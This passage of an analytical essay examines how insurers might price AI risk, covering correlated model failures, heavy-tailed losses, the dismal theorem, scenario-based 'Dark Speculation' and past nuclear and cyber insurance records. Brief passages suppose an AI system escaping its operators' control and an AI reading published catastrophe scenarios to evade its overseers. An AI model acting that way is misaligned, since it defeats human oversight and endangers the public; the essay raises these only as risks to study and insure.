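Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon argues that correlated losses are a more serious obstacle than the size of any one loss. He told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a very large loss at one company, but can't readily price an AI provider's mistake that creates "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" for many companies, as Leung and colleagues report. *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses* (Visavadia, 2026) reports that Aon has since repeated the warning. Aon arranges insurance and reinsurance, so it benefits when clients take this risk seriously.

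By the same reasoning, Leung and colleagues judge that the failure of a shared model does not meet the criteria of independent losses, a bounded maximum loss and a premium that buyers would pay. They see no limit to the loss because the number of users is large and growing.

Insurers cover other correlated losses, such as those from hurricanes, but Leung and colleagues argue that a hurricane has an outside cause and a measurable severity, while a model failure has neither. An insurer can also spread hurricane risk by covering houses in both Florida and Japan, since one storm won't hit both. But Bolivar reports in *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries at once.

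The argument about price depends on how many users would have a claim after a shared failure. Two companies may use the same model for different work, and one may have a person check its output. In the earlier example, a failure that affected 20% of policies led to a price of $30,700 for $1 million of cover, before expenses. If it affected every policy, the price would be about $118,000. Some businesses might pay $30,700, but few would pay $118,000. Leung and colleagues show convincingly that claims would not be independent, but they don't estimate the share of policies affected, so their conclusion that nobody would pay is less certain.

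They say a significant provider failure that caused widespread losses without seriously disrupting the insurance market would prove them wrong. The CrowdStrike outage came close to this for ordinary software. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is a weaker test, because businesses had only three days to start depending on it.

Trout and colleagues consider the risk of many policies paying out at once low or manageable for now. Insurers that sell AI cover typically exclude large outages at foundation model providers and keep limits in the tens of millions of dollars. Leung and colleagues add that Munich Re can contain losses on its performance guarantees by capping each one, and can spot a cluster of failures early through regular vendor reports.

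These measures work partly because few companies have bought AI policies. A limit caps the loss on one policy, but 20 policies with limits of $50 million could still cost $1 billion, and 10,000 policies with limits of $1 million could cost $10 billion. Trout and colleagues point out that an insurer can't enforce the exclusion without logs that show whether the provider's model or the customer's own software caused the loss. Neither measure limits the silent exposure in older policies, where Trout and colleagues think most of the risk lies.

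Exclusions also change what an AI premium measures. In the earlier example, an insurer that excluded the shared failure could charge $10,260 before expenses, while one that covered it would have to charge $30,700. Both would insure the same policyholders and AI systems, but the lower premium would not reflect the chance that a shared model fails.

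## Pricing catastrophes without loss data

The largest AI losses that insurers worry about have not happened yet, so underwriters have no past claims to average. But leaving these losses out of the price in effect assumes that they will cost nothing. Statistics and economics can narrow the range of reasonable prices a little and explain why it stays so wide.

### What a quiet period rules out

A period without disasters is still evidence. Suppose a certain kind of AI catastrophe has not occurred in ten years. If its chance is p each year, the chance of ten quiet years in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a long quiet period would have only a 5% chance:

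(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%

Ten years without a catastrophe are therefore compatible with an average of one about every four years. An insurer would need about 600 such years to rule out a yearly chance above one in 200, the level that regulators typically use to set capital requirements.

The usual best estimates of the frequency and size of losses do not help when no losses have occurred. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) estimate frequency as the number of events divided by the number of years, which is zero if nothing has happened. Their formula for the variance of that estimate also gives zero, so an insurer that applied it would conclude with certainty that there was no risk. The average size of a loss is undefined, because the calculation divides by zero events.

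Statisticians can avoid estimating a zero chance of loss by starting from a neutral prior assumption, but they disagree about what counts as neutral. After ten years without a loss, one common assumption gives a yearly chance of 8.3% and another gives 4.5%. For a $1 billion loss, the choice of assumption alone changes the expected cost from $83 million a year to $45 million.

Even the 26% bound depends on conditions that AI may not meet. The chance must be the same every year, each year must be independent of the others, and someone must be able to recognise the event when it occurs. If the underlying rate had doubled every year, ten quiet years would be compatible with a 78% chance in the tenth year and a 95% chance in the eleventh. The record would rule out almost nothing because most of the risk would be recent. Annual doubling is not an extreme assumption, since use of frontier AI grew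 faster than that from 2023 to 2025 in Trout and colleagues' index. Counting uses instead of years would correct for growth in use, but not for new capabilities.

### Heavy tails and policy limits

The size of a catastrophe is as uncertain as its frequency. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if enormous losses, though rare, are common enough to have a large effect on the average. The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If the smallest loss is $1 million, the chance that a loss exceeds x million dollars is:

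Chance of exceeding x = 1 ÷ x^α

The tail exponent α determines how quickly the probability of a loss falls as its size grows. Doubling the loss threshold x makes a loss above it 2.8 times less likely when α is 1.5, but only half as likely when α is 1.0. The table compares three exponents.

| Tail exponent | Median loss | Mean loss | Mean payment under a $25 million limit | Chance that a loss exceeds $1 billion |
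|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | $2.6 million | 1 in 32,000 |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | $3.75 million | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1.0 | $2 million | Infinite | $4.2 million | 1 in 1,000 |

At an exponent of 1.0, each doubling of loss size adds the same amount to the average, so losses between $1 billion and $2 billion add as much as losses between $1 million and $2 million. Without a cap on losses, the average is therefore infinite. Real losses are limited by how much there is to lose, which makes the average finite but dependent on where that ceiling is. With a ceiling of $1 trillion, the average would be $14.8 million.

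A policy limit hides most of the tail's effect, so the price of a limited policy gives little information about the tail. Suppose a company has a 1% chance of a loss each year, and expenses and profit take 30% of the premium. Before any risk loading, cover up to $25 million would cost about $37,100 at a tail exponent of 1.5 and $60,300 at 1.0. The second price is only 62% higher, although the mean loss without the limit rises from $3 million to infinity. An outsider also couldn't tell from the price that the tail was responsible, because a 1.44% chance of a loss with an exponent of 1.5 leads to about the same premium as a 1% chance with an exponent of 1.1.

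Losses below the limit don't settle the question either. If an insurer had 50 losses above $1 million and estimated an exponent of 1.1, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.8 to 1.4. The mean loss could be as low as $3.5 million, or it could be infinite. The insurer would need more than 450 such losses to distinguish 1.1 from 1.0.

Nobody has measured the exponent for AI losses. Trout and colleagues think the distribution could become heavy-tailed if insurers and developers do little to control the worst losses, partly because agents' capabilities are improving faster than their reliability. Cyber losses are a plausible comparison, since the average loss in Biener and colleagues' data was more than 20 times the median. But the cyber exponent is only a starting guess, because a cyberattack and an AI system that gives bad advice cause harm in different ways.

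### When pooling stops helping

Heavy tails make pooling less effective even when risks are independent, because one huge loss can outweigh everything else in the pool. Suppose an insurer exchanges one whole Pareto risk for a 1% share in each of 100 similar risks. For very large amounts, the chance that its loss exceeds a given amount changes by roughly this factor:

n^(1 − α), where n is the number of risks

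Pooling 100 risks cuts the chance of a very large loss to 10% of its original level if the exponent is 1.5, but only to 63% if it is 1.1. At 1.0 pooling makes no difference, and at 0.8 it makes a very large loss 2.5 times as likely, because the insurer now has a 1% share in each of 100 risks, any of which could produce a loss so large that even 1% of it is ruinous.

Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden, in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets*, show that a market can fail even if insurers together have enough capital to share the risk fully. They consider heavy-tailed losses and limited liability, where an insurer's owners can lose no more than they have invested. A little diversification can then be worse than none, while a great deal is better than either. Each insurer would gain from a large reinsurance pool, but none wants to be among the first few members. If each expects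 the others to stay out, nobody offers the cover. The paper suggests that a central agency could help bring insurers together.

Ordinary AI policies mostly avoid this trap. A $25 million limit cuts off the tail, so pooling works as long as one cause does not produce claims on many policies at once. Catastrophe cover for a frontier developer could fall into the trap, because the tail could be heavy far beyond any limit now on sale and insurers have limited liability. There are also too few frontier developers to form a large pool, which would be a problem even if the tail were thin. Trout and colleagues propose that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. A mutual would solve the coordination problem by putting the developers in one organisation, but the pool would still be small.

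### Prices for unknown probabilities

Underwriters also charge more when they don't know the odds of a loss. *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993) reports surveys of how actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers set premiums. All three groups wanted higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous, meaning that they had no agreed or reliable figure for it. Fear of insolvency also influenced them.

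Charging more because the probability of a loss is uncertain is hard to justify by arithmetic for a single policy. If the chance of a $1 million claim is equally likely to be 0.5% or 1.5%, the expected loss is $10,000, the same as if the chance were known to be 1%.

Ambiguity matters more to an insurer with many similar policies, because an error in the estimated probability affects all of them. In the earlier example of 10,000 independent policies, each with a known 1% chance of a $1 million claim, the standard deviation of total losses was about $10 million. If the chance is either 0.5% or 1.5% for every policy, the standard deviation is about $51 million. The 1-in-200-year loss rises from $126 million to about $178 million, and the cost of capital rises from about $260 to $780 per policy. The price before expenses rises by only 5%, although a wider range of possible probabilities would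 raise it more.

If several insurers bid for an ambiguous risk, the one with the lowest estimate usually wins, and that estimate is more likely than the others to be too low. An experienced insurer therefore adds a margin to its price in case it wins because it underestimated the risk.

AI meets the main condition for this extra charge, since underwriters lack reliable probabilities for even fairly ordinary AI losses. Part of the premium therefore reflects underwriters' uncertainty about the risk. If a trusted laboratory established that the chance of a claim was exactly 1%, the price in the example would fall, even though the AI system would be no safer.

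### The dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman reached a more alarming conclusion about unknown probabilities. He considered how much people should give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. The answer depends on how bad the future might be, because an extra dollar is worth far more to someone who has lost nearly everything.

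His argument begins with a bell curve for future growth. If everyone knew the width of the curve, the chance of an outcome five standard deviations below average would be about one in 3.5 million. But people have to estimate the width from a limited number of observations, and the true width may be greater than they estimate. With ten observations, allowing for this raises the chance to about one in 3,700. More data lowers the estimated chance of extreme outcomes, but no finite amount restores the thin tail of the original bell curve.

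Weitzman then weighs each outcome by its effect on welfare, using a standard assumption that the value of an extra dollar varies inversely with the square of consumption. If consumption fell to 1% of its present level, an extra dollar would be worth 10,000 times as much as today. At 0.1%, it would be worth a million times as much. In Weitzman's model, the probability of a disaster falls as the disaster gets worse, but the value of an extra dollar eventually rises faster than the probability falls. The probability-weighted average value of an extra dollar therefore grows without limit as worse disasters are included.

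To obtain a finite answer, Weitzman sets a floor under consumption and ties it to the value people place on survival. The floor is 1% of present consumption if they value survival at about 100 times their yearly consumption, and 0.1% if they value it at about 1,000 times. Under the dismal theorem, the price of a guaranteed unit of future consumption rises without limit as the value placed on survival does, however much data people have. For climate change, Weitzman assumed a 5% chance of eventual warming above 10°C and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. He called these estimates wildly uncertain and argued that the uncertainty made the danger harder to ignore.

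The main objection came from William Nordhaus, another economist of climate change. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus, 2009) accepts that the choice of probability distribution matters greatly, but concludes that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. Nordhaus (2010) describes these as conditions on both the structure of the uncertainty and people's aversion to risk. If the tail is thin enough, or if the value of an extra dollar stops rising at some level of poverty, the result is finite and economists can use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

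Weitzman had anticipated part of this reply. He agreed that anyone can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or changing the measure of welfare, but said the answer then depends on where the cut is. A one-in-a-million chance of consumption falling to 1% of its present level adds about one cent to the value of a guaranteed future dollar, while the same chance of it falling to 0.1% adds a dollar. Nobody has good evidence about how low to set the floor on consumption. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the particular form he gave them.

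Weitzman's reply is a better defense of concern about extreme outcomes than of any particular number. In *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, Anthoff and Tol look for a statistical test, which involves estimating a tail exponent like the one in the Pareto example. Climate economists can at least estimate that exponent from models that simulate damage at different temperatures. AI researchers have no comparable model for estimating a distribution of losses from a system's capabilities.

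AI fits the theorem's assumption about limited data at least as well as the climate does. Weitzman treats every observation as a draw from one unchanging distribution, whereas last year's AI incidents came from different systems. He notes that the results are even stronger in a version of the model where the world keeps changing. The theorem also assumes unlimited exposure, and Weitzman makes an exception for risks that can damage only a small part of what a person or society owns. An AI policy with a $25 million limit falls under this exception, so the theorem gives an insurer no reason to refuse it. The theorem could apply to society as a whole if AI might destroy most of what people value, but no insurer sells cover for that.

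### Losses beyond private markets

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to offer limited cover for AI catastrophes that cost less than about $50 billion per event, such as those caused by a failure at a widely used supplier. They expect almost no private cover for larger events, which they call societal-scale risks. Their examples are bioterrorism that AI makes possible and the loss of human control over an AI system.

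They present the line as a rule of thumb and don't derive it from a calculation of insurers' capital. They place two past events well above it: the September 11 attacks, at about $150 billion, and the COVID-19 pandemic, at about $20 trillion in American losses (in 2026 dollars). But the attacks caused only $42 billion of direct property damage, and the $150 billion figure includes lost output that insurers mostly did not cover. Whether an event is above the line can therefore depend on which losses are counted, and an insurer needs to count what its policies would pay.

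The cost of capital explains why private cover becomes so expensive near this level. Suppose a group of insurers offers $50 billion of cover for an event with a yearly chance of one in 200. The expected loss is $250 million a year. If the insurers had to hold the rest of the $50 billion as capital, at a cost of 10% a year, they would need almost $5 billion more. The price before expenses would be about $5.2 billion, or 21 times the expected loss. In practice, the same capital could also support unrelated cover, such as hurricane insurance, which would lower the price. Sharing capital this way would be harder if an AI disaster also caused the financial markets where insurers invest to fall.

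Governments can carry larger losses because they can tax and borrow. Trout and colleagues point out that governments already do this, since they usually provide disaster relief even without a formal promise. A government that formally agreed to cover losses above a certain level could ask for safety measures or a premium in return. It could also share summary results from classified tests of whether frontier models help people build weapons. Private underwriters cannot get this evidence any other way, and it would help them price the layers of cover they keep.

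No arrangement of this kind can cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay one. A policy that promised $1 trillion after extinction would have an expected payout of zero whether the chance of extinction was one in a billion or one in two. Insurance premiums therefore can't reflect extinction risk, however well insurers understand AI. Humanity's survival so far doesn't help insurers estimate the risk either, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived.

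Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers might still help indirectly by covering smaller accidents with the same causes as catastrophes. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of the co-authors, proposes that courts add punitive damages after a near miss, in proportion to the uninsurable harm the developer risked. Suppose an AI system escapes its operators' control and does $10 million of damage, and a court decides that there was a one in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in harm. The developer would owe a further $100 million. If insurers covered such damages, their premiums would reflect part of the larger danger. But the court would need to know the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen, and nobody knows it. Other scholars would limit punitive damages to make liability easier to insure.

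### How Dark Speculation works

Carpenter and colleagues start from the problem that a harm has to be identified before anyone can estimate its probability, and nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI. A drug regulator worried about liver damage already knows which harm to look for and only has to find out how often the drug causes it. People also tend to treat the worst event on record as the worst that could happen, a habit that the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

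Their proposal builds on an exercise that American terrorism insurers already carry out. The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program gives insurers a detailed description of an imaginary attack and asks what they would pay. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and the description includes the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. Insurers estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' injuries. They don't estimate how likely the attack is, which is the main thing that Carpenter and colleagues would add. The procedure has six steps:

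1. An agency, which could be an insurer, a non-profit organisation or a government body, writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates the chance of the event over a given period and the loss if it happens.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters follow real incidents and update their estimates for those.
4. The agency combines the estimates for real and imagined events.
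5. The agency publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. The agency writes another story and the process begins again.

A story has to identify what each person or AI system does and how each event leads to the next. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 New York subway passengers to it. The most useful stories include a point where someone could have prevented the disaster, because companies and governments can then put a safeguard there. In the subway case, the AI company could watch for suspicious requests and alert the security services.

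The writers and underwriters work separately so that a frightening story does not get a high probability just because its writers believe it. The separation matters most for events so bad that even a small probability might lead a regulator to ban or delay an AI system. Carpenter and colleagues admit that if the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the process could produce a worse estimate than no speculation would.

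### The model behind it

The mathematical model sorts catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that they have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round of writing moves an event from the last group into the imagined one. In every group, risk can change gradually or through sudden jumps, and the method estimates only the jumps. It assumes that they arrive at random at a constant average rate, so a quiet year makes the next year neither safer nor more dangerous. The estimate of yearly losses is:

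Expected loss = (rate × average loss for observed events) + (rate × average loss for imagined events)

The table applies this to four types of event with invented figures.

| Type of event | Yearly rate | Loss per event | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed: an agent destroys a client's data | 1 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Imagined: a logistics network stops | 1 in 100 | $300 million | $3 million |
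| Imagined: a regional power grid fails | 1 in 500 | $5 billion | $10 million |
| Imagined: a criminal releases a pathogen | 1 in 2,000 | $40 billion | $20 million |
| Total | | | $53 million |

Someone who counted only observed events would estimate $20 million. Carpenter and colleagues allow for the chance that this person also notices some of the other dangers. If that chance were 30% for each of those dangers, the estimate would average about $30 million, still $23 million below the total.

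One judgement can change the total substantially. If the underwriters put the chance of the pathogen at one in 500 instead of one in 2,000, the total would rise from $53 million to $113 million. They could not tell from the available data which probability was right.

Carpenter and colleagues find that speculation helps most in the early rounds, when people have overlooked the most possibilities. They would keep adding stories as long as the expected benefit of another one exceeds the cost of writing and pricing it. More detailed stories cost more, but in the model they make the underwriters' estimates vary less.

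### What speculation cannot fix

The model's central result is that people who don't speculate underestimate the risk. Carpenter and colleagues prove this only relative to the speculators' own estimate, and they assume that the underwriters' errors about the size of losses average out to zero and that nobody can do better without speculating. If the underwriters all overestimated pathogens tenfold, the person who ignored pathogens might be closer to the truth. Nobody can check an estimate for an event that never happens, whereas hurricane underwriters eventually learn whether they were wrong.

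It is also unclear how to combine several stories about the same danger. A story that specifies a date and place has almost no chance of coming true exactly, so underwriters have to treat it as an example of a wider class. The model averages the probabilities of stories of the same type. Suppose ten writers each describe a different route to a pathogen release, and each route has a one in 1,000 chance of occurring. The average is one in 1,000, but if the routes are separate, the chance that at least one occurs is about one in 100. The model could therefore understate the risk by a factor of ten even if the underwriters estimated the probability of each story correctly.

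Carpenter and colleagues discuss several other limits. The estimate leaves out events that nobody has imagined, and people who have worked through many scenarios may become too confident that few are left. The basic model also treats each jump as independent of the last, but real disasters can come in clusters because attackers learn from one success how to repeat it. Publishing the stories could give criminals ideas, and an AI system trying to avoid detection could read them and choose something its overseers had not thought of. Keeping some stories secret would reduce this danger but prevent other experts from checking them.

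The procedure is also subject to the problem behind the dismal theorem. If one story ends in the destruction of humanity and the underwriters assign it an enormous loss, that story will determine the total almost regardless of its probability. Carpenter and colleagues warn against letting the worst imaginable case decide policy and want each story to include how people would respond.

Their underwriters also risk at most some reputation by answering a hypothetical question, whereas an insurer that sells catastrophe cover too cheaply may go bankrupt. Asking the underwriters to insure a small share of each scenario at their own estimate would give them a reason to be careful. This would work for a power failure that could plausibly happen within a few years. But for an event expected once in 2,000 years, nearly all of them would collect the premium and never learn whether they had charged enough.

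## How well insurers have priced rare catastrophes before

Insurers have covered rare disasters with their own money at stake, so their past premiums test their judgement better than answers to hypothetical questions do. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, reviews their record on nuclear accidents, cyberattacks, pandemics and terrorism. He concludes that insurers price a risk competently once they have recognised it.

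His most striking evidence is a 1981 study of nuclear power, which he reports inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The US government's latest study at the time had estimated one in 20,000. The insurers had hardly any claims data, but Trout writes that a 1992 analysis of accident records showed their estimate was more accurate than the government's.

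### Where the two nuclear figures come from

The government's figure comes from the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Its engineers listed the failures that could start an accident and traced each one through a tree of further failures to its possible outcomes. They estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, give or take a factor of five. Wood (1981) points out in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* that this estimated frequency is too low if the engineers missed any accident sequence.

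Insurers never stated the other figure. Chernick, Fairley and colleagues (1981), in *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, derived it for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American reactors. They took the premiums that reactor owners paid in 1981 and ran the usual pricing formula backwards. The average reactor paid $380,000 a year for liability cover, and about 30% of that went to expenses. Large accidents made up about 99% of claim costs, and the researchers assumed that each would cost the insurers between $73 million and $92.5 million. With the higher cost, the calculation is:

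Chance of a large claim = $380,000 × 0.70 × 0.99 ÷ $92.5 million = 0.28%, or about 1 in 350

The lower cost gives a probability of about 1 in 280. Premiums for damage to the reactors themselves give between 1 in 330 and 1 in 570. After correcting for investment income and refunds, Chernick and colleagues estimated about 1 in 400, with extremes of 1 in 200 and 1 in 750.

Their figure is the chance of a large insured loss, which can occur without a core melt. The Reactor Safety Study predicted that most core melts would do less than $1 million of damage to other people's property. Chernick and colleagues therefore called the two sets of results "not strictly comparable". But the difference in definition doesn't explain the whole gap. They calculated that even if every core melt used up the full liability limit, the government's figure would justify a premium of only about $12,700, while reactor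 owners were paying at least 20 times that.

A bigger problem for Trout's argument is that insurers charged these premiums in 1981, after the 1979 partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American reactors of the standard commercial type had then run for about 500 reactor-years, and Chernick and colleagues counted 517 by early 1981, or 416 without the small early plants. Anyone could have reached a figure close to 1 in 400 by dividing one accident by either number. The researchers also took several inputs, including the 99%, from the costs of that accident. Their result therefore can't show that insurers anticipated the accident.

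### What insurers charged before Three Mile Island

Older premiums provide a fairer test. In 1973 Herbert Denenberg, a former insurance commissioner of Pennsylvania, presented an estimate at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. Insurers were charging $1,000 a year for each $1 million of liability cover between $40 million and $95 million. Expenses took 42% of that, leaving $580 for claims, which implies about one accident of that size in 1,700 reactor-years.

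Wood applied Denenberg's method to a loss the size of the one at Three Mile Island, where insurers settled the public's damage claims for $25 million. The pre-accident premiums implied one loss of that size in 1,060 reactor-years, whereas the government's Reactor Safety Study implied one in 33,000. One had actually occurred in about 500. By that measure, the insurers had underestimated the risk by a factor of two and the government by a factor of 66. Because Wood compares forecasts of the same loss, his calculation supports Trout's claim better than the study Trout cites does.

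Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, made a similar calculation for an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", a legal category that includes radiation releases that put five people in hospital. The average liability premium had reached $800,000, which implied a yearly chance of about 0.9%.

| Estimate | Basis | Event | Chance per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor Safety Study | Engineering analysis, 1975 | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |
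| Denenberg | Premiums, 1973 | Public claims above $40 million | 1 in 1,700 |
| Wood | Premiums before the accident | Public claims of $25 million | 1 in 1,060 |
| Chernick and colleagues | Premiums, 1981 | Large insured loss | 1 in 400 |
| Dubin and Rothwell | Premiums, mid-1980s | Extraordinary nuclear occurrence | 1 in 110 |

Dubin and Rothwell note that their figure was at least 30 times the NRC's estimate. They suggest that insurers saw more danger than the regulator did, that nuclear insurance was extremely expensive to run, or both. Their calculation assumes that administration took 60% of the premium. If it took 30%, the same premium would imply a chance of 1.6%.

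### How much one accident can prove

The conclusion that favours the insurers rests on one accident, Three Mile Island. One event in 517 reactor-years gives a 95% confidence interval from about one in 90 to one in 20,000 per reactor-year. Wood calculates that if the government's estimate for a loss of that size had been right, the chance of one happening so soon was only 1.5%. The accident is therefore good evidence that the Reactor Safety Study was too optimistic, but one event is too little data to tell whether the true rate was one in 400 or one in 1,700.

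Taylor (1992), in a memo to the NRC's chairman titled *Status Report on Changes in the Probability of a Core Damage Accident*, reported that the risk of such an accident had fallen substantially since the 1970s. His staff had examined near misses and estimated how likely each had been to end in core damage. A few events dominated the results, and a fire at the Browns Ferry plant accounted for 93% of the total for 1975. Taylor warned of "large uncertainties" in the absolute level of risk, and the memo doesn't discuss insurers, so it doesn't settle how well they priced the risk either.

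In an earlier round of this research, the NRC examined 169 events. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities run to oversee their own safety, concluded that the study overestimated the frequency of severe core damage by a factor of 30, according to a letter from the NRC (1983). INPO's calculation was itself biased, because it added recent years of operation without the near misses from those years. But a thirtyfold disagreement is almost as large as the fiftyfold gap that the research is supposed to resolve.

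The longer record is less favourable to the insurers. The United States has since run roughly 100 reactors for more than four decades without another core-damage accident. At a rate of one per 400 reactor-years, it would have had about ten. Devanney's *The Probability of Exceeding the NRA Insurance Cap* counts about 22,500 reactor-years worldwide. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima melted at least part of five reactor cores, or one for every 4,500 reactor-years. That rate is about one-eleventh of the insurers' supposed estimate and about four times the government's.

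This means the nuclear case is not proof that insurers can estimate rare disasters accurately, though it doesn't prove that the 1981 premiums were too high, because reactors became safer after Three Mile Island. Before the accident, insurers' estimates were closer than those of the government's engineers, which were too low. Dubin and Rothwell report that the NRC later raised its figure for a core melt sixfold, to one in 3,300.

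### Why nuclear insurers could price at all

Nuclear insurers had few customers and knew a great deal about each one. They shared the liability risk through a single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which sent specialist engineers to inspect every site. Dubin and Rothwell explain that the pool set a premium according to a reactor's size and location, then adjusted it for safety after two years of operation. The adjustment ranged from a 20% discount to a 30% surcharge, so the worst plant could pay about 60% more than the best one of the same size and location. It reflected radiation exposure, containment and the plant's record with the regulator. Trout reports that the pool's ratings correlate with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that INPO normally keeps private. This correlation is better evidence of skill than the accident estimates, because it compares many plants and doesn't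 depend on a single disaster.

American nuclear law also made the insurers' task easier by directing liability to the plant's operator and limiting the amount (Trout, 2024, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*), so insurers don't have to predict how a court would divide the blame among an operator, a builder and a parts supplier. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set the limit, with private insurance paying first and a larger source of money covering losses above that.

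| Date | Private insurance | Next layer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $60 million | $500 million from the government | $560 million |
| 1987 | $160 million | About $500 million from reactor owners, at up to $5 million per reactor | About $660 million |
| Today | $500 million per site | Payments from the industry | Over $16 billion |

The current amounts come from the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*. Private insurers now supply about 3% of the total cover, down from about 11% in 1957, and the amount they offer has hardly grown since then after inflation. Their premiums have never had to cover the full cost of a disaster like Chernobyl. European law has a similar structure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes minimum layers of €700 million from private insurers, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from governments jointly.

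Premiums for policies with low limits, including AI policies, do not reflect the full cost of the worst accidents. *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000) examines a Canadian reactor whose owner paid $125,000 in 1995 for cover up to $75 million. If the whole premium went to claims and every accident used up the limit, the premium would imply one accident in 600 years. It would not show how far the damage might exceed $75 million.

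### The utilities' mutual and peer inspections

The Three Mile Island accident cost the plant's owner far more than it cost the public. The clean-up came to an estimated $1 billion, more than three times the reactor's property insurance, and the company arranged $412 million of credit to replace the lost electricity. Utilities then formed Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that pays for replacement power during long outages. In 1981, its policies covered up to $156 million for a single reactor, starting six months into an outage. After a large loss, NEIL could charge its members up to five times their annual premium, which gave each utility a financial reason to care how well the others ran their plants.

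NEIL's power to demand more money or return it also made its prices hard to interpret. Chernick and colleagues could say only that its premiums implied a chance of a full-limit loss between one in 64 and one in 757.

NEIL requires its members to join INPO, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings. INPO took the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. INPO could apply this pressure because its members feared that another accident would damage them all.

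Some evidence suggests that inspections and shared targets helped make reactors safer. The industry aimed to cut automatic emergency shutdowns to 1.5 per reactor a year, and by 1990 the average was about 1.6. Taylor credits INPO's evaluations as well as new equipment, better training and stricter regulation, but says nobody can measure how much each contributed. Insurers may therefore have benefited from safety improvements that regulators would have required anyway.

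### The cyber insurance record

Cyber insurers have many more claims to learn from, but their prices have been less stable. The usual measure of their performance is the loss ratio, the share of premiums an insurer pays out in claims. Trout gives 40% to 60% as a typical target. A ratio above 90% suggests the insurer charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims.

Trout argues that cyber insurers have priced catastrophes fairly well. In 2017 the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet the industry's cyber loss ratio that year was only 32.4%. This is weak evidence, because most of the NotPetya losses fell on older policies that did not mention cyberattacks, so they were not counted in the cyber loss ratio. Trout's figures for specialist insurers with large, complex cyber policies are more relevant. From 2015 to 2017, only the worst 5% or so of these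 insurers had loss ratios above 100%, and most of those recovered within two years.

Cyber insurance premiums set in 2019 were a poor estimate of the claims that followed. Ransomware attacks multiplied in 2020 and 2021, loss ratios rose sharply, and insurers quickly raised their premiums. Trout blames the COVID-19 pandemic, which moved millions of people to poorly protected home computers and gave criminals new fears to exploit. He therefore counts the losses as a failure to foresee a pandemic, and points out that loss ratios and premiums later returned to their earlier levels. But insurers already knew about ransomware, and the recovery could reflect the stricter security requirements they introduced after the losses as much as the end of lockdowns.

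An insurer's premiums can be accurate in total even when its prices for individual customers are wrong. Suppose a careful company has an expected loss of $2,000, a careless one has an expected loss of $18,000, and both pay $20,000. The insurer's expected loss ratio is 50%, which is on target, but the careful company pays ten times its expected loss and the careless one pays barely more than its own. Trout accepts that the industry's results are weak evidence of how accurately insurers price particular customers. Results also differed widely between insurers. In 2017 the industry paid out about a third of its cyber premiums in claims, but the worst-hit specialists of that period paid out more than they had collected. Some of that difference was probably luck, but an outsider who relied on a single insurer's premiums could have been badly misled.

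### Schwarcz and Wolff's objection

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw a pessimistic lesson from cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (August 2025). By Trout's account, they argue that insurers will find it very hard to price the risk of a particular frontier AI company. Premiums would depend mostly on facts underwriters can easily check, such as the company's size and the sector where customers use its products, so insurers couldn't offer safe developers lower prices if they couldn't distinguish them from reckless ones.

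In a December 2025 reply, Trout agrees that the problem is serious but notes that a government agency would face it too, since most of the expertise is inside the AI companies. He adds that insurers can require precautions without knowing exactly how much each one reduces the risk. Cyber insurers, for instance, refuse cover to companies without multi-factor authentication, and an AI insurer could demand protection against prompt injection.

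Trout's main argument is that crude prices are still useful. If premiums rise with the scale of a company's operations, the company has to pay now for harm it might cause later, and may release products more slowly. Economists distinguish between how much of a risky activity people do and how carefully they do it. Trout thinks crude premiums can improve the level of activity even if they do little to make companies more careful.

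This is a reasonable defence of insurance as public policy, but it leaves a much weaker case for using premiums as evidence of how safe a developer is. A price based on revenue and sector would show that a large developer is a bigger risk than a small one, which nobody doubts, but not which of two large developers has the safer models. Required precautions may likewise make every policyholder safer without making any premium more informative.

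### Risks that insurers had not considered

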